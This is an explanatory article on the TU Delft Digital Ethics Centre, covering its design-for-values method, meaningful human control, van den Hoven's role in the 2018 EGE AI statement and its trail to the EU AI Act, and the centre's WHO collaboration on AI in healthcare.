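# The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre and its work on AI governance

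## What the centre is and how it turns values into design requirements

The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre, also called the Delft Digital Ethics Centre (DDEC), is a research centre at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Its philosophers and engineers study the ethics of artificial intelligence and other digital technology, and they work with companies and public bodies that use it. Their guiding idea is that a value such as privacy or fairness has little effect on a machine until somebody turns it into a property that an engineer can build and a regulator can check.

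TU Delft announced the centre's launch on 16 May 2022. Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology, initiated the centre and is its scientific director. Stefan Buijsman, who wrote his doctorate on the philosophy of mathematics before turning to AI, is its managing director and co-founder, according to *Pioneering Philosopher in AI Ethics and Mathematics*, a profile on the course site Riseupp.

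TU Delft listed two partners in the centre's launch announcement: UWV, which administers Dutch unemployment and disability benefits, and a group of banks. The university also asked how to prevent another *toeslagenaffaire*, the scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It later added a hospital laboratory with the Erasmus MC hospital and the software company SAS.

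The centre's current size is hard to establish. Its public description, TU Delft's *Delft Digital Ethics Centre*, lists three research themes (design methods, moral values, and values to do with knowledge, such as explainability) but no staff numbers or budget. Colleagues from Luxembourg visited in June 2025, and their report, the University of Luxembourg's *ULIDE meets DDEC to explore BeNeLux collaboration on Digital Ethics* (2025), mentions three years of growth, also without figures. They heard talks on medical AI, responsibility for harm done by automated systems, and "dark patterns", interface tricks that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

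Van den Hoven had built institutions of this kind before. According to WHO's biography, *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, he was founding scientific director of what is now the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology, a joint venture of the Dutch technical universities, from 2007 to 2013, and he edits the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. An earlier biography, Stanford HAI's *Jeroen van den Hoven*, lists him as director of a Delft institute for design for values. The introduction to *Designing in Ethics*, a 2017 book he published with fellow philosophers Miller and Pogge, describes how people who tackle large public problems soon feel overburdened by conflicting value commitments. By the university's own count, Delft researchers had already spent two decades developing the method that the centre offered to outside partners.

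### From a value to a requirement

Design for values means building moral values into a technology while people are still designing it, instead of judging the finished product. The Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) uses the phrase in *Design for values* to cover several approaches. The best known is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s in the study of how people use computers. All of these approaches assume that technology is not neutral. A design makes some actions easy and others awkward, so it partly determines the moral outcome before anyone uses the technology.

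In van de Poel's account, designers first identify the values at stake by consulting laws, codes of conduct and stakeholders, including people who will be affected by the system but won't use it. They don't adopt stakeholders' views uncritically because, as van de Poel notes, some people think it important to treat other races or sexes worse, and that does not make discrimination valuable. Designers then decide what each value means, translate it into requirements, resolve conflicts, test a prototype, and monitor the product in use.

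The tool for the translation step is the values hierarchy, which van de Poel proposed in 2013. It has three levels. The top level is a value, such as beauty in architecture. The middle level consists of norms, which state what respecting the value means in a given context, for example that a building should follow the classical tradition. The bottom level consists of design requirements that are concrete enough to check. Designers can work downwards from a value, or they can start from an existing requirement and ask which norm or value it serves. Working upwards is useful for a system that somebody else has already built, because it reveals value judgements that nobody wrote down.

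One case van den Hoven named at the launch was that of banks that want to use AI to find suspicious transactions, which he said they must do in line with "privacy and equality". By October 2022 he was chairing a committee for banks that jointly apply AI against money laundering, according to TU Delft's *Developing and maintaining values in a digital society* (2022). The design requirements below illustrate how these values could be applied and do not come from those banks.

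Suppose a model gives every payment a risk score, and human analysts review the payments with high scores. The analysts are the direct stakeholders. Account holders and the victims of the crimes that the money came from are indirect stakeholders.

The bank has to decide what it means by privacy before anyone can write a requirement for it. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions. If privacy is secrecy, the system should collect as little data as possible. If it is control, customers should decide who sees what, usually by giving informed consent. If it is contextual integrity, an idea of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, information should flow only where the norms of the setting allow. For example, patients expect their doctor, but not their employer, to know their medical history. Control fits badly, since a money launderer will not consent to monitoring. Secrecy fits only in part,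 because the bank already holds the payment data. Contextual integrity seems the best match, because customers can accept that a bank checks payments for crime and still object if the resulting scores influence their mortgage.

| Value | Norm in this context | Illustrative design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The bank uses risk scores to detect crime and for nothing else | Marketing and credit systems cannot read the scores. Analysts see a customer's name only after they open a case. The system deletes scores of unflagged payments after 30 days. |
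| Equal treatment | Innocent customers run the same risk of a wrongful flag, whatever their background | Before each release, a test shows that the share of innocent customers flagged differs by at most a tenth between groups. Each flag comes with reasons that an analyst can reject. |

An auditor could check every entry in the right-hand column, but the figures of 30 days and a tenth do not follow from the values above them. Someone has to choose them, and the hierarchy lets others see and dispute that choice.

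### When two values conflict

The table contains conflicting requirements. To test whether innocent customers of different backgrounds run the same risk, the bank must know their backgrounds, but a bank that is careful about privacy would rather not hold that sort of data.

Van de Poel lists four ways to handle such a conflict. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. They can respecify, which means looking for another adequate interpretation of one value that does not conflict with the other. Or they can innovate by finding a new design that avoids the conflict.

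*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel, 2012) sets out the moral argument for the fourth route. It begins with the moral dilemma, which TU Delft's course page *Dilemma of Moral Overload* describes as a situation in which an agent ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both. An agent with too many such obligations is morally overloaded. The standard reaction is to weigh A against B and pick the weightier one, and the paper grants that sometimes nothing else is possible. But the unmet obligation leaves a "moral residue", and the paper bases a second-order principle on this residue, an obligation to reshape the world so that people can meet all of their first-order obligations. Van den Hoven credits the idea to the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus in lecture slides. A dilemma exists only because of how the world happens to be, and technology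 can change that by adding options. Engineers therefore have a special responsibility to prevent dilemmas as well as to choose well within them.

Van den Hoven states this conclusion most plainly in a Dutch essay in *Nederland in ideeën*. He argues that if innovation can let us avoid a dilemma tomorrow, or meet more obligations than we can today, we have a moral duty to innovate now. He immediately weakens this to a duty to try, since nobody can guarantee success. As evidence he cites two Dutch failures, the national electronic patient record and the smart electricity meter. Both failed in the Senate over privacy objections, which he thinks their developers had paid too little attention to from the start. The cases show that a project can fail when ethics is considered too late, but they don't show that an earlier start would have produced a design the Senate accepted.

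The argument works rather well for the bank's problem with background data. An outside body, such as a statistics office, could hold the data on origin, compare them with the bank's flags, and report only the error rate for each group. The bank would learn whether it treats customers equally without learning where any of them come from. Weighing privacy against equality from the start would have sacrificed some of one or the other unnecessarily.

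The duty to innovate is harder to apply in other cases, partly because of timing. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies the idea of moral overload to governments, discusses the demand to trace all infected citizens while respecting their privacy. It argues that some such dilemmas are false because a creative solution exists. Many others result from earlier bad decisions, such as cuts to health budgets, and in the pandemic they arose together, leaving decision makers no chance to prevent them. For these decision makers, a duty to innovate implies what they should have done years earlier, and perhaps what they should do next, but it doesn't settle which obligation to break now.

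Some conflicts will also remain under any design, and the bank faces one. In the table, equal treatment means an equal risk of a wrongful flag. It is just as natural to require that a flagged customer from one group be as likely to be guilty as a flagged customer from another. In an invented example, two groups have 10,000 customers each, with 100 launderers in group A and 200 in group B. The model catches 80% of the launderers in each group and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. Group A gets 80 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so a flag is right 45% of the time. Group B gets 160 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so a flag is right 62% of the time. To bring group A up to 62%, the bank would have to cut the wrong flags there to 49. Innocent members of group B would then be twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as innocent members of group A.

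If the groups differ in their true rate of laundering and the bank catches the same share of launderers in both, the two demands conflict mathematically. The only useful model that can meet both is one that never flags an innocent person. Innovation can still reduce the harm a little. A more accurate model harms fewer people, and each error does less damage if an analyst reviews the account before the bank freezes it. But the bank still has to choose which demand to meet. The argument from moral overload can't help with that choice, so the designers have to go back to setting minimum thresholds or reinterpreting equality.

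The argument also has a drawback, because a duty to innovate takes time from the other duties of someone who already has too many. Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, raises a different worry, that people may lose something of value if technology relieves them of moral struggle. This seems to me a weaker objection in the bank's case, where the customer gains nothing from an analyst's agonising.

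### Meaningful human control

Delft's best worked-out example of turning a value into design requirements is "meaningful human control". The phrase began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats agreed that humans, not computers, should stay in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. Hardly anyone could say what this required of engineers. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory, which they meant to cover cars and hospital robots as well as weapons.

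Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for control. A person who presses a button whenever a light goes on is present and even causes the result, but controls very little. Their account of control draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines.

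They call the condition about reasons tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also do so robustly, meaning that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It scored well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A bank's model that has learned to flag certain postcodes because analysts used to search there would fail in the same way, however high its scores.

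The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who is in no state to make choices at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Even if everyone means well, nobody meets the condition when the programmers know a model's limits but assume the users will answer for it, while the users accept responsibility but overrate the model.

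These conditions lead to requirements at three levels. Engineers can make the machine more responsive. They can also simplify its surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane so that they never encounter cyclists. Institutions can train and license the people involved, after checking whether a human supervisor is in practice able and motivated to step in. The two philosophers argue that control is necessary for a good system but not sufficient, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is fully in control of it. They leave open whose reasons a system should track, which depends on the norms in each setting.

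Later Delft researchers have tried to give engineers more practical guidance. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, looked for "actionable properties" that developers could build in. Kuilman finds problems with both conditions in his doctoral dissertation, *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (2025), which Buijsman co-supervised. Tracking presupposes that a designer can know all the relevant reasons beforehand, which he considers highly improbable. Tracing relies on who caused what and who knew what, so it gives poor answers about harms that nobody foresaw, or about a user whom the design invited to act badly but did not force. Also, once a society has arranged itself around a technology, as it has around cars, changing that technology becomes very hard, even when it keeps putting the same people at a disadvantage.

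He proposes three remedies. Developers could cap the number of users, so that a system does not become too entrenched to change. They could also make the system contestable throughout its life, so that people can raise reasons the designers missed and see it change as a result. Finally, tracing should rest on norms about who ought to answer for what, as well as on facts about cause and knowledge. These proposals belong to different levels of the values hierarchy. A cap on users is a checkable requirement once someone sets the number. Contestability is closer to a norm, and a bank would have to make it more specific, for instance by requiring that a customer can challenge a flag and get a reasoned answer within two weeks. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) extends this inquiry to AI assistants that adapt to individual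 users.

### Whose values, and in what order

Kuilman's doubt about who decides what is relevant is a version of the main objection to design for values. Critics say that the approach requires designers to build in values without specifying whose values count or how to rank them. *Technology Development as a Normative Practice*, a paper on values in engineering that uses dam building as its case, reviews several proposals, including van den Hoven's, and finds that engineers still lack a concrete rationale for prioritising values when they conflict in actual work. The bank that must choose between two readings of equality has the same problem.

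Van de Poel replies that critics have attacked the approach from both sides. Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that it has no normative basis, and a year later Alan Borning and Michael Muller objected that it assumes universal values too readily. He takes both objections as signs that designers work among people who disagree about values and are unsure about morality. He thinks committing to a single moral theory would make the method worse. Instead, he proposes that stakeholders deliberate about which values they have good reason to hold and look for what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. They may agree on a set of requirements while still disagreeing about the values behind them.

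This is a fair reply to the charge of having no theory, but it is less convincing on whose values count, because the answer then depends on who takes part. Van de Poel himself warns that negotiated compromises can reflect the powerful and neglect marginal groups and future generations. In the bank's case, the compliance department will take part, but a customer who sends money to relatives abroad and keeps having her account blocked may well not, unless someone seeks her out.

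Van de Poel also writes that there are few good examples in which designers applied the approach to several values from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the result. He adds that there are not yet good methods for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. On the centre's homepage, TU Delft calls the design approach the way to achieve responsible technology "both effectively and demonstrably". By van de Poel's account, doing so demonstrably is still a research goal, and the centre's own list of open questions includes how to verify that a piece of technology embodies the relevant values.

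## The 2018 European ethics statement and what EU law took from it

Van den Hoven's best-documented influence on European policy came through the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that advises the European Commission, the EU's executive. In March 2018 the EGE published a statement on AI with nine ethical principles. Van den Hoven was the statement's rapporteur, the member who prepares a text for the others. The Delft centre opened only in May 2022, so any influence the statement had is attributable to him and the EGE rather than to the centre.

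### The EGE and van den Hoven's place in it

The European Commission created the EGE's predecessor in 1991 to advise on biotechnology and replaced it in 1997 with the EGE, which covers all science and technology. *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156*, amended in 2024, sets out how the group works. After an open call, the Commission's President appoints up to 15 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They receive expenses but no pay, and they normally adopt texts by consensus. The Commission provides the secretariat and must agree to the work programme, so it has some say over what the group studies.

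The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies only gives advice. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) carries a notice that the views are the group's own and not an official position of the Commission. Fifteen members adopted the statement, including van den Hoven and the legal scholar Laura Palazzani. In *The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, Palazzani (2026) describes how the group looks for points of agreement among people who differ on science, ethics and law. That may be why many of the statement's principles are broad. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which sentences are van den Hoven's.

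Van den Hoven probably joined the group on 30 March 2017, when the Commission appointed a new group of 15, according to the European Commission's *President Juncker and Commissioner Moedas Appoint New EGE to advise Commission* (2017). An undated list of appointees from RI-LINKS2UA, a project on research links with Ukraine, includes him. The Commission reappointed him in early 2022, according to TU Delft's *Jeroen van den Hoven reappointed in European Group on Ethics* (2022). Barbara Prainsack, the group's chair, lists him as a member for 2022 to 2025 in *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*. He was still a member in June 2026, when the group published an opinion on how the EU should value nature. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *New EGE Opinion on Valuing Nature* names him among the members who worked on it.

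WHO's undated biography calls him a "permanent member" of the EGE, but the 2021 decision includes no such position and limits members to three terms of at most three years each.

### What the EGE proposed

In 2018, the EGE said that the ethics of AI had become a "patchwork of disparate initiatives". Engineers' associations, companies and universities had each written principles. Some countries had passed laws on self-driving cars, while others had done nothing. The group warned that uneven rules could lead to "ethics shopping", in which developers move their work to places with lower standards, but it gave no example of a company that had done so.

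The group called for a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework, developed through a broad public debate led by the EU. It drafted no rules itself but asked the Commission to find out whether existing law was adequate or new rules were needed.

The passage closest to van den Hoven's own philosophy applies the argument from moral overload to self-driving cars. Debate on these cars often came down to whether a car should swerve to hit one pedestrian instead of five, or to other versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which every available choice kills someone. The EGE objected that this framing reduces ethics to counting deaths and leaves out earlier questions, such as which design decisions led to the predicament.

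It is good advice about where engineers should put their effort, but some collisions will remain unavoidable, and the car's software will still respond to them in some way. Trolley cases can also show how people will receive a technology. *Digital age 'desperately' needs ethical and legal guidelines* (Roberts, 2018) reports on a conference in Toulouse where van den Hoven spoke. Another speaker, Ebru Burcu Dogan of the Vedecom Institute, described research in which people favoured a car that would kill its driver to save five pedestrians but did not want to buy one.

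The nine principles rest on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The table gives the most concrete demand under each.

| Principle | Most concrete demand |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | The law limits how far people can be led to believe that a machine is a human being. |
| Autonomy | Systems are transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or switch them off. |
| Responsibility | Developers and users serve only a social and environmental good that democratic deliberation has determined. |
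| Justice, equity and solidarity | Developers prevent bias in data sets, or detect, report and neutralise it as early as possible. |
| Democracy | People have a right to education or information about new technologies. |
| Rule of law and accountability | Governments clarify who is liable for damage. |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Developers strictly test systems before release, including for resistance to hacking and for "emotional safety". |
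| Data protection and privacy | Systems do not run on data that people have not given informed consent to use. |
| Sustainability | Policies give priority to protecting the environment. |

In the values hierarchy, most of these demands are norms and not yet design requirements. An engineer who reads that systems need strict tests for emotional safety still doesn't know what to test or what result would count as a pass.

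### The argument about autonomy

The EGE puts the word "autonomous" in quotation marks whenever it describes a machine. In philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to set one's own norms and choose one's own goals. It involves self-awareness and acting on one's own reasons and values, and the group attributes it only to human beings. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates without human control. The group concludes that no artefact, however advanced, can have the moral standing of a human person, and that people cannot shift moral responsibility onto artefacts.

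In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for damage they cause. The EGE cites the committee report behind that request.

The EGE is right that a car does not become a moral agent because engineers call it autonomous, but this does not show that no machine could ever be one. That depends on whether a machine could have self-awareness and reasons of its own. A definition cannot settle that question, and the EGE offers no separate evidence on it.

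A being can also have moral standing without autonomy. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia cannot set their own norms, yet they have full human dignity. Showing that machines lack autonomy is therefore not enough to show that they lack moral standing.

The EGE's best defence is that it doesn't base dignity on individual abilities. It defines dignity as an "inherent human state of being worthy of respect", so babies have it because they are human. This answers the objection about babies but makes the argument from autonomy redundant, because machines then lack dignity simply by not being human. Anyone who doubts that only humans can have such standing will want a reason for that restriction. The argument from autonomy still supports the more modest conclusion that calling a machine "autonomous" is no reason to grant it standing, and that people who want to grant it need a better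 reason.

The claim about responsibility is stronger than the claim about standing and doesn't depend on it. A small child has full moral standing, yet its parents are responsible for much of what it does. A machine that owns nothing cannot compensate a victim, and blaming it would let its makers and users escape responsibility. The EGE goes too far when it extends this to responsibility "in whatever sense", because its own list of senses includes causing harm and being legally liable. Machines do cause harm, and the law already holds companies liable, which aren't human either. Whether a robot with its own insurance fund should be liable depends on incentives and fair compensation, not on the meaning of autonomy.

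The EU has not created electronic persons. The AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts its duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI.

### From the statement to the AI Act

On 9 March 2018, the date of the statement, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence* (2018) invited applications for an expert group that would write ethics guidelines "building on today's statement". Three days later, before anyone had begun to write the guidelines, TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described the statement as their "cornerstone". Because the invitation carried the same date as the statement, the Commission must have prepared the expert group before the public could read the EGE's call for a process, so the publication of that call cannot have prompted the group's creation.

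In its April 2018 communication on AI, the European Commission repeated that the guidelines would build on the EGE's work, and added that they would draw on similar efforts elsewhere. It named the Asilomar principles from a Future of Life Institute initiative, a draft declaration from Montréal, and ten principles from the trade union federation UNI Global Union.

In June the Commission appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on AI. Two of them, Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe, came from Delft, according to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). Van den Hoven was not a member. ALLAI, an organisation the two women co-founded, issued a press release titled *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day*. In it, both said they were proud to have contributed to the guidelines, but neither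 specified which parts.

The expert group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records. The guidelines begin with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. From these the group derived seven requirements:

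- Humans oversee the system, and it leaves people able to make informed choices of their own.
- It is secure and reliable, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- It protects personal data, and its developers control the quality of the data and who has access to them.
- Developers can trace and explain its decisions, and users know that they are dealing with AI.
- It avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it.
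- It serves society as a whole, including future generations, and spares the environment.
- Auditors can examine it, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

Developers can then use a checklist to see whether they meet each requirement. The progression from principles to requirements to checks closely resembles a values hierarchy, but this doesn't show that the group took the format from Delft.

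The expert group writes in the guidelines that it builds on the EGE's nine principles. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also credits the EGE and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency "in particular".

The four principles are closer, however, to a list drawn up in 2018 by AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. AI4People compared six sets of principles, including the EGE's, and condensed 47 principles into five. Four came from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The fifth was explicability. Floridi also sat on the expert group, whose final list matches AI4People's except that it has no separate principle of doing good. The EGE's work therefore reached the guidelines both directly and through AI4People's list.

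The last link is recital 27 of the AI Act. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties. Recital 27 refers to the 2019 guidelines, lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles, and encourages developers to apply them where possible. It does not mention the EGE. Every step from the statement to the Act is therefore documented, but the trail leads only to a recital, so any influence on the binding articles has to be judged separately for each of the statement's demands.

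### What became law and what did not

Disclosure is the best case for the statement's influence on EU law. The EGE wanted legal limits on machines that pass for humans. A month later the European Commission wrote that people should know whether they are communicating with a machine, and the 2019 guidelines repeated the point. Article 50 of the AI Act now requires providers to design systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, with an exception for some law-enforcement systems. But the EGE did not invent the idea. A group of British researchers had proposed in 2010 that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and California passed a law against some undisclosed bots in 2018.

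The evidence is weaker for social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their general behaviour. The EGE compared scoring to a caste system because scoring treats people with different properties as different kinds of people. But it made this comparison while discussing moral questions, and did not name scoring in any of its nine principles. Press reports about China's plans had already made the subject familiar by then, and the High-Level Expert Group recommended a ban on mass scoring in June 2019.

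The Act's ban is also narrower than the EGE's objection. It applies when a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Banks may still score people for credit, under stricter rules.

The EGE asked that users be able to intervene in a system or terminate it. It also endorsed meaningful human control, a principle whose philosophical theory van den Hoven had helped to write. Article 14 of the Act requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. The people overseeing the system also need suitable training and authority. This is close to what the Delft philosophers wanted, but the Act uses the term "human oversight", as the 2019 guidelines did, and restricts the duty to high-risk systems. EU data protection law had already given people a qualified right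 not to be subject to fully automated decisions. The general idea of human oversight has a documented path into the Act, but the Act's link to Delft's theory is only one of similarity.

In July 2018, van den Hoven also called for institutions to inspect, test and certify AI, like those that already existed for food and aviation. The Act requires checks before high-risk systems go on the market, but these come from EU product law, which had long applied similar procedures to machinery and toys.

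Several demands did not become law. On privacy, the EGE suggested considering two new rights, one to meaningful human contact and one "to not be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". Researchers at the Dutch Rathenau Institute had proposed very similar rights to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in 2017. The Act contains neither right, though it forbids manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and the use of profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A shop may still profile its customers and nudge them to buy, within the limits of data protection and consumer law.

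EU law also never adopted the demand for informed consent to all use of data. Data protection law accepts other grounds, such as a legal obligation, and banks rely on these to monitor payments for money laundering. EU law also does not require companies to show that the purpose of their AI was approved through democratic deliberation. The EU extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, but in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

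### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the High-Level Expert Group, attacked its guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He called them "ethics washing", meaning that industry promotes ethical debate to delay regulation. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring. By his account, industry members objected to the term, and the final text used "critical concerns" instead. He counted only four ethicists among the 52 members. He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

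The European Commission's own language gave him some support. In 2019 it called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" that would give European companies a competitive advantage through a trustworthy brand.

Binding law did follow the guidelines. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, is now partly illegal. The Commission had also written in April 2018 that self-regulation could provide only a first set of benchmarks. This answers the prediction that ethics would take the place of law, but not his complaint about how the guidelines came about. It also doesn't show that the guidelines produced the law, since Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019 as part of her bid for the Commission presidency. The Act does not cover military systems, so autonomous weapons remain outside it.

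The EU has since delayed some of the Act's duties. The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The December 2027 date applies to systems that help public bodies decide who is entitled to benefits, the kind of decision that UWV, the centre's partner since its launch, makes every day.

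## Advising the World Health Organization and testing its principles in a hospital

The centre has a formal role in health policy, though it had none in the making of the AI Act. On 6 March 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, made it a WHO Collaborating Centre on the governance of AI for health, as announced in 4TU.Health's *TU Delft becomes WHO Collaborating Centre on AI healthcare governance* (2025). It still held that status a year later, according to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026). The centre also works with a Rotterdam hospital to turn WHO's ethical principles into requirements for the software that doctors use.

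### What the designation involves

A WHO Collaborating Centre is an institution, or part of one, that carries out agreed work for WHO. The idea dates from 1949, when the World Health Assembly decided that WHO should use existing research institutes instead of founding its own. WHO (2026) counts more than 800 of these centres.

WHO requires an institution to complete at least two years of joint work with it before designation. The designation lasts four years, so Delft's will end around March 2029 unless WHO renews it. WHO and the institution agree on a workplan, which may include training, technical guidance and research under WHO's leadership. Each activity must serve WHO's programmes and have more than local scope, so a project for a single Dutch hospital would not qualify.

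The designation confers no regulatory power. Delft cannot approve or ban a medical AI system, and it is not allowed to represent WHO. Advising governments on policy and law remains WHO's task. Applicants need high scientific standing, but WHO does not grant the designation simply to recognise a centre of excellence.

The designation brings no money. WHO expects each centre to pay for the work from its institution's budget or from funds it raises elsewhere. A centre should not accept support for an activity from a company with a direct commercial interest in the outcome, such as an insulin manufacturer when the work concerns diabetes treatment. WHO also bars the designated institution from accepting tobacco or arms companies' support for any of its work.

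The rule on commercial interests matters in Delft because SAS, a partner in the hospital laboratory, sells AI software and could gain from guidance on how hospitals should choose or test it. The rule covers the centre's work for WHO, so SAS's role in the laboratory does not in itself break it, but the centre has to keep its WHO work separate from the laboratory. The rule partly addresses the wider objection to ethics research paid for by clients.

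WHO calls Delft the first collaborating centre on AI for health governance, and it is the first with AI governance as its designated subject, but other centres had already advised WHO on AI ethics for years. WHO's collaborating centre for bioethics at the University of Miami hosted WHO's first meeting on the ethics of AI and big data in 2017, as Goodman, Litewka and colleagues (2023) recount in *Global health and big data*. The Global Network of WHO Collaborating Centres for Bioethics (2023) also lists support for WHO's AI guidance among its contributions.

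WHO currently has advisers besides the Centre. In September 2025, WHO/Europe set up its own advisory group on AI for health, with ten members chosen from 330 applicants (WHO/Europe, 2025).

### WHO's six principles and Delft's part in them

WHO appointed an expert group on the ethics of AI in September 2019 and held a consultation the following month, according to WHO's *Big data and artificial intelligence*. In 2021 it published the group's guidance, which the UN's telecommunications agency later reissued as ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The guidance has six principles:

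- AI should protect human autonomy, so people stay in control of medical decisions.
- It should promote well-being, safety and the public interest.
- Developers should make it transparent, and explain it in terms that its users understand.
- Someone should be responsible for it and answer for any harm.
- It should include everyone and treat them equitably.
- It should respond to the needs of the place where people use it, and be sustainable.

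Van den Hoven was one of 21 outside experts who contributed. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics chaired the group, and Rohit Malpani, a consultant, was the lead writer. Another Delft academic, Juan Durán, was an external reviewer.

TU Delft is therefore correct that van den Hoven contributed to the principles, but it would be hard to identify any one person's influence on them. Goodman and colleagues report that researchers had counted 36 sets of AI principles by 2020. WHO's experts wrote the first international set specifically for health, but most of its content was familiar.

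Van den Hoven's influence is much easier to see in the chapter on how to build ethical technology. It recommends design for values, explains the approach in a box, and cites a handbook he co-edited and an article he wrote with Evgeni Aizenberg. The box uses the value of privacy to illustrate the three levels of a values hierarchy. One norm that follows from privacy is informed consent, and a matching design requirement is that patients must actively opt in. Another norm is confidentiality, which engineers can meet with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while they remain encrypted.

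The chapter's first recommendation to designers is the "translation of moral values into specific context-dependent design requirements". The Delft Digital Ethics Centre's *WHO Designation Ceremony* (2025) describes WHO's reports as an application of the centre's approach. This recommendation supports that description and is stronger evidence of Delft's influence than anything in the AI Act. However, the guidance is not binding, and it presents design for values as one of several approaches, alongside open-source software and more diverse development teams.

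The same expert group guided a second document in 2024, on large multi-modal models, which are generative AI systems that can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance has more than 40 recommendations for governments, companies and healthcare providers, according to MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. Van den Hoven is again among the contributors listed in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, by Malpani, Reis and colleagues.

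When WHO designated the centre, the Dutch trade publication ICT&health reported in *TU Delft to advise WHO on deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025) that the centre had already established frameworks with WHO for both AI and generative AI. That cannot be right for the 2021 guidance, because the centre did not yet exist. Van den Hoven contributed to that guidance as one of many experts.

Goodman and colleagues, including several people behind the 2021 guidance, later wrote that "principles alone do not provide guidance" and called for specific tools that would let programmers put ethics into practice. In March 2025, Buijsman described the centre's task similarly, saying that WHO had come to Delft to make its frameworks concrete.

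### From a principle to a hospital requirement

The centre tries to do this through the Responsible and Ethical AI in Healthcare Lab (REAiHL), which belongs to the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a network of Dutch research labs. According to ICAI's *REAiHL Lab*, the lab's mission is to formulate concrete design requirements based on WHO's principles.

According to the lab's June 2023 announcement (TU Delft, 2023), the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam leads the work, supplies the clinical problems and applies the models to patients. Delft contributes its method for translating values into requirements and studies how to show that a model benefits patients and fits into the working day of doctors and nurses. TU Delft did not specify what SAS would contribute. The plan included five PhD students and began with intensive care, eventually aiming for a framework for the whole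 hospital. Michel van Genderen, an intensive care doctor at Erasmus MC, started the lab.

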